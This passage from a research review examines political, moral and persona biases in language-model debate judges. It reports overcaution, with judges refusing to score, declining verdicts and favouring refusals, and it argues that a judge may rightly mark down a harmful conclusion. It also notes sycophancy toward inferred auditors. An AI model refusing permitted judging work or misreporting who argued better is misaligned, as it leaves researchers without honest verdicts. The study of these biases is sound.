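where Jᵢ is the share of debates on issue i that the judge gives to the left-wing side and Rᵢ is the share that side deserved to win. Anyone can count Jᵢ, but Rᵢ has no answer key. The number of issues also matters. If a judge's stances were independent and equally likely to point either way, it would favour the left on at least 7 of 10 issues about 17% of the time, but on at least 15 of 20 only about 2% of the time.

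Most research on the politics of language models measures the positions models take when asked for their own answers, not the verdicts they give when judging debates.

### Leanings in models' own answers

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, since revised), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues told models to act as US Supreme Court justices and choose a side in 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. They used the pattern of votes to place models and real justices on one scale from liberal to conservative. They left out models that answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases, and compared the remaining 32 with 15 justices. All 32 were to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives, and the most liberal models were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson, a Democratic appointee.

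Even so, most of the models agreed with justices appointed by each party about equally often, because many of the court's decisions are unanimous or nearly so. The positions on the scale therefore depend mainly on the cases that divided the court. The justices' individual votes were available for only 1,444 of the 1,749 cases.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) studied what models write when nobody asks for an opinion. The researchers collected 212 political issues and thousands of writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. Eight models from late 2024 wrote about each issue, and another model classified each text as for, against or neutral. The researchers could compare the results on 20 of the issues with the votes of self-identified Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions.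 They scored each group from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour).

The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On ten issues they were more extreme than either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), while the largest model from each family scored about −0.5. The 20 issues were the ones the two sources had in common, so they may not represent American politics as a whole.

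Evidence from Germany is similar. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that compares a voter's views with the positions of German parties. The models' answers were closer to the positions of left-leaning parties, especially when the models were larger. The language of the questions also affected the answers.

### Why answers do not predict verdicts

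A person with left-wing views can still decide that the right-wing debater won, and a model might do the same. Even a model's own answers can show different leanings depending on how they are measured. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, GLM 5 Turbo and Nemotron 3 120B were among the models nearest the centre when they acted as justices, but among the most liberal when they acted as voters answering a national survey. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal as a member of Congress but among the most conservative as a voter. If a change of role can alter the models' ranking this much, a model's survey answers are a poor guide to how it will judge debates.

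A model's average political position can hide opposite stances on individual issues. Acting as a voter, Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. If its verdicts followed these positions, it would favour the liberal side in debates on the first three issues and the conservative side in debates on policing.

Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared models' answers to survey questions under several descriptions of the person asking. Models answered a researcher from the left-leaning Center for American Progress much as they answered an academic with no stated affiliation, but naming the conservative Heritage Foundation moved their answers far from the default. Some of the leaning in ordinary surveys may therefore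 be sycophancy towards a questioner the model assumes is liberal, and a debate prompt may contain different clues about who is asking.

Some models also refuse to take a position when asked directly but will judge when given arguments. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on 107 contentious American issues, with and without human-written arguments. Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time. Adding arguments greatly reduced refusals on such topics, even when both sides had the same number of arguments.

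### Direct tests of scores and verdicts

Fewer studies directly test how models assess other people's political arguments. Some projects assume that models judge fairly. *LLM-POTUS Score* (2024), a scheme for scoring US presidential debates, presents language models as a "highly professional, unbiased, and efficient" alternative to human judges, whose politics influence their assessments.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, directly tested reward models, which score text so that developers can train other models on the scores. They gave several reward models pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Every open-source reward model they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. This shows a leaning in how the models judge other people's text, but the texts were short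 statements of position with little argument to assess.

Another test keeps the text fixed and changes the supposed speaker. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, four models agreed less with the same statements when the prompt attributed them to a person from China than when it gave no nationality. One of the four was the reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The quality of the argument can't explain the drop, since the words were identical. The result shows a bias against certain speakers, but not necessarily against the policies they support.

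*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested whether judges can recognise a political slant, not whether they reward one. The researchers chose Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges because their own answers had ranged from the right to the left of the models tested. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, the judges gave a left-wing text 50.1 on average, a right-wing text −62.3 and a balanced text 15.5. The scores for the balanced text had a standard deviation of 1.59, apparently across the three judges, so their own politics seem to have made little difference. With only one balanced text, we can't tell whether the judges misplaced the centre or the text leaned slightly left.

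### Two copies of a model arguing to a third

Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025), in *Bias in the Mirror*, came closer to testing debate. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, and added statements based on misinformation or nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. A model first rated its agreement with each statement from −10 to 10. Two copies of the model then argued for and against the statement in four turns, and a neutral copy read the debate and gave a new rating.

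Each model also went through what the researchers call biased debates. The copy defending the model's original opinion was told to argue with hesitation, vagueness and faulty logic, while its opponent argued normally. A judge that follows the arguments should move further from its original opinion after these debates than after fair ones. The table gives the average shifts in English.

| Model | Variation between repeated answers | Shift after fair debates | Shift after weakened debates |
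|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Smaller Llama 3.1 | 0.09 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.09 | 1.72 | 2.57 |
| Jais 13B | 0.00 | 5.56 | 4.78 |

Most of the models began with progressive answers, especially on sexuality. Rennard and colleagues treat a small shift in a model's answers after a debate as a sign of entrenched bias, and they consider Qwen and GPT-4 more entrenched than the Mistral and Llama models. But GPT-4 shifted more than Mistral Large after fair debates, so this grouping depends partly on which results one compares.

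The difference between the last two columns is more informative. Weakening one side increased Mistral Large's shift by 2.9 points, so the quality of the arguments affected it. The smaller Llama model moved almost nine points in both conditions, so it was very easily swayed, but apparently not by the quality of the arguments. In the published prompts, the side that agreed with the statement always spoke last, so the model may have been following the last speaker. It may also have moved towards a neutral rating after reading any disagreement.

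Twenty people rated 16 of the same statements before and after fair debates. They generally changed their minds less than the models did, except about misinformation and nonsense, and none changed their rating on abortion rights by even one point. Holding firm after a debate is therefore not unique to models. The experiment measured opinions about the statements, not judgments of who won, so it is only indirect evidence about verdicts.

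### Hiding the countries from the judge

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested whether a judge's assessments depended on knowing whose conduct it was assessing. In their main study, they gave seven models pairs of invented war crimes and other violations of international law. The two versions in each pair were identical except that the aggressor and victim were swapped, for example Russia attacking Ukraine in one and Ukraine attacking Russia in the other. Claude Opus 4.5 read both responses in both orders, scored from 0 to 15 how unequally they treated the two countries, and named the country that any difference favoured.

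All seven models were less even-handed about countries in real conflict or tension than about fictional countries and peaceful neighbours, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. But knowing which countries were involved might have biased Claude towards finding unfairness, so the researchers replaced the names in 1,050 pairs of responses with "Country X" and "Country Y" and removed leaders, capitals and other clues. Claude could then identify both countries in only about 10% of the pairs involving real rivals.

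Hiding the countries' names hardly changed the size of the scores. They fell by 0.25 points for real rivals and 0.05 for fictional countries, which leaves an effect of 0.20 points from knowing the identities. Claude's judgement of which country the responses favoured changed much more. Among pairs involving Israel in which Claude named a favoured country, it named Israel in 78% with the names visible and 50% with them hidden. The share fell from 79% to 54% for the United States and from 84% to 65% for South Korea, but only from 82% to 72% for Ukraine. The shares moved towards an even split for 11 of 24 countries.

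These shares come from small samples, and complete reversals were uncommon. When Claude named a favoured country in both versions, it named the same one 92% of the time. Much of the change probably came from pairs in which it named a country in only one version. Abboud and colleagues point out that the names could have prompted either prejudice or relevant knowledge of the world, and their design can't separate the two.

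For debates, the direction of the effect matters more than the average size of the score, because the verdict depends on which side the score favours. A judge could give equally large margins with and without the debaters' party names and still favour one party more often when it sees them. Masking names is a good test for this kind of bias, but it can't hide which side of a policy question is left-wing, because a speech for gun control still supports gun control without the speaker's name.

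### A matched-argument test

To test a judge for policy leanings, researchers need debates in which both sides argue equally well. Having one author write both speeches removes differences in skill between authors, but the speeches may still be unequal. Röttger and colleagues found that the more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely critical ones when told to (a correlation of −0.65). A model that favours car bans might therefore write a weaker speech against one. The opposite can also happen. Carro and colleagues found that arguments against the writer's own stance got better ratings.

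For the car ban, a panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents could rate each speech for clarity, evidence and relevance. The researchers would keep only pairs of speeches that both camps rated about equally. They would then write a mirrored topic, in which the ban already exists and the motion is to lift it, and match a new pair of speeches in the same way. The judge would read every pair in both orders. Suppose it gives these verdicts:

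| Motion | Role of the side supporting the ban | Debates that side wins |
|---|---|---|
| The city should ban private cars from its centre | Proposes the motion | 70% |
| The city should lift its ban on private cars | Opposes the motion | 50% |

The side supporting the ban wins 60% on average, 10 points above the 50% expected from matched speeches. The side proposing the motion also wins 60% on average (70% and 50%), so the judge has a separate 10-point preference for whoever proposes a motion. If the researchers had tested only the first motion, they would have attributed the full 20 points above 50% to the judge's opinion of cars.

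This still measures a stance on one question. To find a leaning, researchers would repeat the test on many issues and average the results, which sets Rᵢ at 50% by design. The issues should come from several countries, because every party in one country may support a policy that only the left supports in another. Researchers should also check the effect of language, since Rennard and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more conservative answers on social issues in Chinese than in English.

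The test also needs a baseline for meaningless variation. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening line of a prompt, the judge still scored the difference between the two responses at 2.54 on average, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries. Most of the apparent unfairness would therefore have appeared without swapping the countries.

### Outcome-based arguments

Moral leanings need not follow party lines. A judge might prefer arguments about an act's consequences to arguments about duties or rights. In a debate on the car ban, one supporter might estimate how many asthma attacks it would prevent, while another might argue that children are entitled to clean air, however many attacks the ban would prevent.

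None of the experiments above tested this preference in debate verdicts. Triedman and Shmatikov mention a study by Hendrycks and colleagues, which found that models from around 2020 did not follow utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics. We can't infer much about current judges from models that old.

A judge with no moral leaning could also favour outcome-based speeches, because they tend to contain figures and forecasts and many judging prompts reward detail. Having each side argue once from outcomes and once from rights would separate a preference for outcome-based arguments from a preference for one side. If the outcome-based speeches still win more often on average, giving the rights-based speeches as many concrete details would show how much of the preference comes from detail.

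A single score for outcome-based reasoning could still mislead, because such reasoning combines at least two ideas: that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that harming one person can be right if it helps enough others. A judge might accept the first idea in a debate about clean air but reject the second in the dilemma about paralysing one patient to save four. Averaging its verdicts on both kinds of question could make it look neutral when it has a definite view on each.

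### Explaining a lopsided record

Suppose the left-wing side wins 70 of 100 ordinary debates spread over 20 issues. The judge may be biased, the left-wing debaters may have argued better, or the right-wing side may have relied more on false claims. The same explanations would apply if the right had won 70. Three changes to the debates would help to distinguish them:

| Change | If the judge is biased | If the arguments were unequal | If one side relied on false claims |
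|---|---|---|---|
| Match the speeches in quality but leave factual errors in | The lead remains | The lead disappears | The lead remains |
| Replace false claims with accurate ones | The lead remains | The lead remains | The lead disappears |
| Use a judge with the opposite leaning | The lead shrinks or reverses | The lead remains | The lead remains |

A lead in real records will often have more than one cause, so each change may remove only part of it. Bias can also be hard to distinguish from unequal arguments. Jenny, Billeter and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Jungle of Bias*, had a model score speakers in US presidential debates on qualities such as preparation and academic tone. If a judge rewards an academic tone and one party's speakers use it more, that party will score higher even if the judge has no preference between the parties' policies. Whether this is unfair depends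 on whether tone should count toward the verdict.

On factual questions, such as those about COVID-19 and climate that Rahman and colleagues used, a judge that consistently rejects false claims is judging correctly, even if most of those claims come from one party. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones and removed the explicitly political material they found in the data, but the models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases. Such a pattern can be hard to interpret, because the left-leaning statements may have fitted the facts better or may only have resembled the true statements in style.

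*Poli-Bias* partly tests the factual explanation. In 22.3% of the main pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as false for one country but not the other, probably because one version was closer to what it had learned about the real conflict. Telling it to accept the stated facts reduced its unevenness score by 1.08 points, from about 5. So some of what looked like favouritism towards a country came from the model's judgements about what was plausible.

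Correcting false claims is harder when the dispute is about a forecast. If the car ban's opponent predicts that shops will lose a fifth of their trade, nobody can yet show that this is false. Experts from both sides could mark each claim as supported, disputed or false before any judge reads the debate, and the researchers could then correct only the false ones. If a judge then dismissed disputed forecasts from the right but accepted equally disputed ones from the left, it would show a political leaning.

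## Effects of harmlessness training on verdicts

A judge may also disfavour a conclusion because it sounds harmful, whichever party supports it. One possible cause is harmlessness training, which rewards a model for avoiding harmful, offensive or dangerous output. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early version in which people tried to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot and marked which replies were less harmful. A second model learned to predict those choices, and developers could use its predictions as a harmlessness score in training. The researchers noted a tension with helpfulness, because a model can be harmless simply by refusing to help.

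Another version of harmlessness training uses a constitution, a written list of principles. A model answers a harmful request, such as a question about whether morning or night is better for shoplifting. A model then uses the principles to criticise and rewrite the answer, and the chatbot trains on the rewritten answers. Neither method teaches a model to judge debates, so any effect on verdicts would be a side effect.

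Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Debater A argues that a bystander on a footbridge should push a large man onto the track, which would kill him and stop the trolley. Debater B argues that the bystander should leave him alone. If Debater A argues better, harmlessness training could still prevent a verdict for A in three ways:

- The judge declines to decide, perhaps because it will not say who should die.
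- The judge marks Debater A down because the conclusion is that someone should kill a man.
- The judge rewards Debater B for caution, such as saying that nobody could be sure enough to act, although B never answers A's main point.

### Declining to decide

Model judges sometimes refuse to judge. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Claude model refused to score two of the six test questions about safety, whatever the answer was, so the average for that category covered only four questions. The original results did not make this clear. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet occasionally declined to answer moral dilemmas until the researchers asked them again to choose.

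Refusal rates can differ greatly between judges. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one judge declined a quarter of their relevance questions while another declined none, even though the prompts were identical. They also warn that rewording a prompt can change whether a judge answers, so excluding refusals can distort a comparison of two prompts.

Suppose a judge reads 100 debates like the one about the footbridge, declines to decide 20, and rules for the side against harming anyone in 48 of the other 80. That side has won 60% of the verdicts. If the judge had decided every debate, its share could have been anywhere from 48% to 68%.

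Researchers shouldn't count a refusal as a win for Debater B either. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) treated refusals as a choice to do nothing. That made sense in their experiment, because the model had to decide what to do and people would die if it didn't act. But a debate judge that refuses to name a winner hasn't sided with Debater B, who argues that the bystander should do nothing.

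### Avoiding direct harm against instructions

*CORDA* also provides the closest evidence that models may resist harmful conclusions. Singh and colleagues gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, with and without an ordered list of moral rules to follow. One list put minimising harm to humans first, which in the footbridge dilemma means pushing the man off the bridge.

All ten models pulled the lever in over 90% of runs when this would save five people by diverting the trolley towards one. When the bystander had to push a man to save the five, nine of the ten models did not push him in more than half of the runs, even under rules that required it. Compliance with the same rules dropped sharply when they required throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for organs.

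Singh and colleagues infer that safety training taught the models to avoid output associated with harm, and that this tendency overrode the rules. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't test the models before safety training. The models could instead have learned the distinction from human writing, since people tend to judge the lever and the push differently.

The paper's broader claim, that models by default put avoiding direct harm above reducing total harm, has weaker support. It relies on nine of the ten models getting their highest scores, without instructions, on a list that puts avoiding direct harm first. But according to the paper's methods section, scores on different lists are not comparable, partly because trained defaults satisfy some lists more easily than others. The results for the lever and the push don't depend on that comparison.

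Some failures to follow the rules were also unrelated to avoiding harm. Command-R 7B was told to put human safety first, but it chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, on the grounds that the robots could help in future rescues.

The models in *CORDA* chose actions and read no debates, so the results are weak evidence of which debater they would rate higher. The results are better evidence of which side a judge would call right if asked, although Debater A's arguments might change that answer too.

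### A bias towards inaction

In the footbridge dilemma, Debater B argues for avoiding direct harm, which also means doing nothing. A judge biased towards inaction would therefore favour Debater B even if it had no aversion to harm. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did.

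In later studies, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, this bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across four models.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, showed neither. Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither, so not just any further training seems to produce them. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models for chatbot use.

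This is close to a before-and-after test, but chatbot tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions and be helpful, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from harmlessness training. And it covered the models' own decisions and advice, not their verdicts on debates.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about blaming training alone. The study gave eight models 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In the first version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will kill the deer only if asked; in the second, the friend will kill it unless stopped. A model that answers "no" when asked whether to intervene lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

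The rate of these double refusals to intervene ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The larger model had the lower rate in all three families compared. For Llama 3.1, the rates were 49.1% for the 8B model and 11.0% for the 70B model. Lee and colleagues didn't study training stages, but if both sizes had similar harmlessness training, something else must explain much of that gap.

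Inaction always meant answering "no" in this test, so the results can't separate a preference for inaction from the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. A debate judge should therefore see the motion worded both ways, such as "Should the bystander push the man?" and "Should the bystander leave the man alone?"

Tuning may also change how a judge assesses intention. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared pretrained and tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on 80 scenarios in which someone knowingly causes a side effect without caring about it. All three tuned models had a stronger tendency than their pretrained versions to rate bad side effects as more intentional than good ones. In a debate about the lever, a judge with this tendency might give too little credit to the argument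 that the one death is only a side effect. But people have the same tendency, and the tuning was again general rather than specific to harmlessness.

### Rewarding refusals and caution

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested whether model judges favour refusals more than people do. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged nearly 50,000 pairs of chatbot replies that users had already compared. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons when users judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama 3 did.

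These raw figures exaggerate the difference, because users declared many more ties than the models did. In fact, ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with users (51%). Leaving out the ties gives these win rates:

| Type of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 26% | 31% | 27% |
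| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |

The models were still much more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but not towards answers with an ethical disclaimer. A debater who hedges still makes an argument, so a hedged speech is more like an answer with a disclaimer than a refusal. The study therefore gives little evidence that judges reward caution in general. It is more relevant to a debater who refuses to argue for pushing the man, since a model judge might penalise the refusal less than a person would.

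Pasch attributes the leniency to safety training but didn't test this explanation. The users may also have been harsher than the model judges because the chatbot had refused their own requests, in which the models had no stake. Asking people to judge replies to other users' requests would show how much this matters.

### Training under different constitutions

The effect of harmlessness training may depend on the principles behind it. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful and trained copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary and half responses to harmful requests, rewritten under one of four constitutions. One constitution was based on consequences, one on duties, one on virtues and one on an AI's subordination to humans.

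The researchers then asked each model whether it endorsed various ethical statements. Training under the consequence-based constitution made models agree more with utilitarian statements and less with duty-based ones, and training under the duty-based constitution had the opposite effect. One of the models trained under the constitution of subordination hedged so much that its views were hard to classify.

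A judge trained under the consequence-based constitution might therefore be more open to Debater A's case than one trained under the duty-based constitution. But endorsing a general statement is quite different from judging a debate, and all of these models were small.

### A before-and-after experiment

A limited search found no experiment in which the same judge read the same debates before and after harmlessness training. Such an experiment could start with a helpful-only model, as Del Pinal and colleagues did. A model fresh from pretraining would be a poor control. When *RedDebate* (2025) used one as a debater, the model failed to engage with the other side's arguments, so it might also struggle to judge them.

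The researchers would train one copy of the helpful-only model on harmlessness examples and another on the same number of ordinary examples. They could also vary the number of harmlessness examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones made models much less harmful, while adding too many made them refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

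Both copies would then read the same stored transcripts in both orders and name the side that argued better. Some debates would be about pulling the lever and others about pushing the man. As in the matched-argument test for political leanings, a panel drawn from both camps would first check that the arguments were equally good. The results might look like this invented example:

| Extra training | Side for sacrificing one person wins: lever | Side for sacrificing one person wins: footbridge | Judge declines |
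|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 52% | 48% | 1% |
| Harmlessness examples | 49% | 33% | 8% |

Compared with ordinary training, harmlessness training lowers the win rate of the side arguing for sacrifice by 3 points in the lever case and 15 points in the footbridge case. The 12-point difference is an estimate of the extra penalty for a conclusion that sounds more harmful. The win rates leave out refusals, so the researchers should also calculate how much the missing verdicts could have changed the results.

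Two additions would help identify the cause. In some debates, the man could already be falling towards the track, and the bystander would have to pull him back to save him. The side for sacrifice would then be arguing for inaction, which would separate an aversion to harm from a preference for doing nothing. In other debates, the researchers could add a cautious sentence to one side's speech, then move it to the other side's. If the sentence helped whichever side had it more with the harmlessness-trained judge than with the control, that judge would be rewarding caution itself.

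### When a judge should resist a harmful conclusion

Even if the experiment found a large penalty, a judge arguably should refuse to reward a brilliant case for killing someone. Singh and colleagues make a related point when they warn that their work doesn't support letting users override a model's safety behaviour at will.

This seems right when the verdict decides what a system does or learns. If verdicts serve as a training reward, a judge that rewards clever arguments for pushing someone off a bridge will train debaters to produce more of them. A judge asked which side is right also has reason to suspect a hidden flaw in an argument for a conclusion that seems clearly wrong. Suppose the judge starts out 90% confident that pushing the man is wrong, and an argument as good as Debater A's is three times as likely to exist if pushing is right. The odds that pushing is wrong fall from 9:1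 to 3:1, so the judge should now be 75% confident and still rule against Debater A.

The defence fails when the prompt asks only who argued better, because marking Debater A down for the conclusion would then misreport the debate. It is also incomplete when every option leads to serious harm. Leaving the man alone means five people die, so the aim of avoiding harm can't settle the verdict by itself. The verdict also depends on a further claim, such as that killing is worse than letting die, which Debater B has to make and defend.

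## Judges given a moral or political persona

The leanings described so far come from a model's training, but developers can also give a judge views on purpose. A persona-conditioned judge is a model told to decide as a person with stated beliefs or background would. A city could have one judge assess the car ban debate as a suburban plumber and another as a parent living in the centre. Whether the city can learn anything about plumbers or parents from their verdicts depends on how it builds the personas and what it wants them for.

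### How a judge gets its persona

The simplest way to give a judge a persona is to add a line of demographics to the prompt. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues gave some judges one randomly chosen attribute from each of five categories (disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation). A prompt could describe the judge as "a lifelong Republican", among other things. The model then has to predict what such a person would think about the question.

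A full profile also states the person's beliefs, so the model has less to infer. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a person's age, gender, income, education, religion and political stance, among other details. They also gave it the person's yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19, such as whether the virus was man-made and whether masks give real protection.

Researchers can also change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Carro and colleagues did this with a method called persona capping. They had a model answer 50 science questions in character, for example as a physicist or as someone afraid of flying. They subtracted its average activations as an ordinary assistant from its average activations in character, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction v that represents the persona. While the model judges, a program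 adjusts its activations h in eight of its layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations h point in the persona's direction v, and τ is a threshold that the in-character activations exceeded about three quarters of the time. The formula changes the activations only when ⟨h, v⟩ falls below τ, adding just enough of v to raise it to τ. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum amount of the persona, not a maximum.

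### What the persona is for

A persona judge that is better at predicting individual verdicts can be worse at representing how a group splits. Suppose 100 plumbers read the car ban debate and 70 of them name the ban's opponent as the winner. A persona judge that always names the opponent will agree with 70 of the 100, but it wrongly suggests that plumbers are unanimous. A judge that names the opponent in 70% of its runs matches the group's split exactly, but it will agree with a randomly chosen plumber only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

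These aims need different evidence. To show that a persona judge can predict one plumber's verdicts, researchers have to compare its verdicts with his and check that it does better than simple guesses, such as assuming that he will keep his initial opinion. To show that persona judges represent plumbers as a group, researchers have to compare the split among the judges with the split among many plumbers, over many debates.

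A city might instead want only to hear a wider range of views. A judge given a plumber's persona could help by noticing that neither debater mentioned how a plumber would carry a boiler to a flat in the centre, even if few plumbers would vote as the judge does. Testing this would mean checking whether the judge raises points that a default judge misses, and whether real plumbers recognise those points as their own.

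### Personas built from real people

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States to judge claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream beliefs, and half were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. They completed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancies. Debate raised the accuracy of mainstream judges from 64.2% to 71.1% and that of sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. After consultancy, the accuracy of sceptics improved to 64.3%, but that of mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to about 56%.

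GPT-4o then judged the claims using these people's profiles. The persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also saw the profile and could adapt to it, and 77.3% when only the judge saw it. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%, and Qwen-2.5-7B without a persona 70.7%. The researchers conclude that persona judges can supervise debates more reliably than the people they are based on.

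That may be a reason to use them to check facts, but it counts against them as imitations of these people, who were right only 70.1% of the time.

The researchers also measured how often the model's verdict matched the person's. The last row in each half of the table is a simple baseline calculated from the study's figures on how often people changed their answers.

| Verdict compared with the person's final answer | All | Mainstream | Sceptics |
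|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | | | |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 52.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o with the person's profile | 64.7% | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| The person's own first answer | 63.4% | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| **Debate** | | | |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 67.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o with the person's profile | 66.1% | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| The person's own first answer | 73.9% | 75.9% | 71.8% |

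Giving the judge the profile raised agreement by 12.5 points after consultancy but not after debate. After debate, the persona judge predicted people's verdicts less accurately than a baseline that assumed they would keep their first answer. The comparison is a little unfair because the model wasn't given that answer, although anyone who wants to predict a person's verdict could ask for that answer.

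Some of the agreement after debate also has nothing to do with resemblance. If two judges are right with probabilities a and b, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on a true-or-false claim with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For people (0.701) and persona judges (0.773 or 0.785), the formula gives about 61%, only 5 points below the observed 66.1%. For people and the default GPT-4o, it gives 58%, 10 points below the observed 67.9%. Claims that are hard for everyone could explain some of both gaps. These figures show no sign that the profile helped GPT-4o predict what a particular person would decide after a debate.

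The profiles contained enough relevant information. The researchers matched claims to survey questions that each person had answered, and those questions resembled the ones in the profile. For example, someone who had said whether masks work might judge a claim about cloth and surgical masks. But judges in this study could question the debaters, so rerunning a session with a model probably produced a different exchange, which may explain some of the disagreements.

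The rise after consultancy is also hard to attribute entirely to the personas. In the published consultancy prompts, the persona judge's prompt, unlike the default judge's, includes a rule that evidence counts as verified only if it comes with a link to its source.

Rahman and colleagues also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only with model judges. They describe results for GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B, without personas, in debate and consultancy. About four fifths of the claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored well. The climate results provide some evidence about debate on a second subject, but none about personas.

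### Judges told to hold a false belief

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a mistaken belief. The experiment covered ten subjects in science and technology, each with a true and a false general belief and ten specific questions with two possible answers. For example, a person who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but it actually banned them.

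The human judges brought their own beliefs. In the main debate condition, 47 held the true general belief about their subject and 45 held the false one. Most of the models had already learned the facts, so the researchers had to supply the false beliefs. For the larger models, they stated the belief in the system prompt. Before any debate, models with an assigned belief chose the specific answer consistent with it 87% of the time, so the assignment generally worked.

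The researchers compared methods on three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B). Persona capping alone produced the intended answer 58.0% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Stating the belief in the prompt raised this to 76.3%, adding demographics to the stated belief gave 77.9%, and combining all three methods gave 79.0%. The differences among the last three results could be due to chance. The demographics were random and unrelated to the beliefs, so these results don't show that demographics are useless for predicting what people think.

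The next table shows how often judges were right before and after the debate. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the share of initially wrong answers that judges with a false belief went on to correct.

| Judge | True belief: before → after | False belief: before → after | Wrong answers corrected despite a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 36% |
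| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 4% |

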